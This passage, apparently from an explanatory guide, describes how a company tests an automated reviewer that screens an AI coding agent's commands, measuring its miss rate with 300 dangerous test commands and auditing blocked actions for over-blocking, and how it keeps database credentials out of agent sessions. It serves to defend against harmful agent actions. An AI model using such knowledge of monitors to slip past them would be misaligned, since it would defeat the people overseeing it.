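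To check whether the changes have weakened the protection, the company writes 300 dangerous commands of the kinds it fears most and tests the reviewer on them in a test environment before and after each change. If the reviewer stops all 300, the miss rate for commands like these is probably below 1%. A few misses would show which setting to tighten. The company also checks a sample of blocked actions each month to see whether the reviewer is stopping too much harmless work.

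None of this protects the customer database from a developer who presses Shift+Tab and approves whatever appears. The company therefore keeps the database's passwords out of developers' everyday sessions. Changes to the database go through a separate release process that requires a recent backup and a second person to check the plan. An agent then can't delete customer records in any mode, so developers can loosen their own prompts without putting customers at risk.
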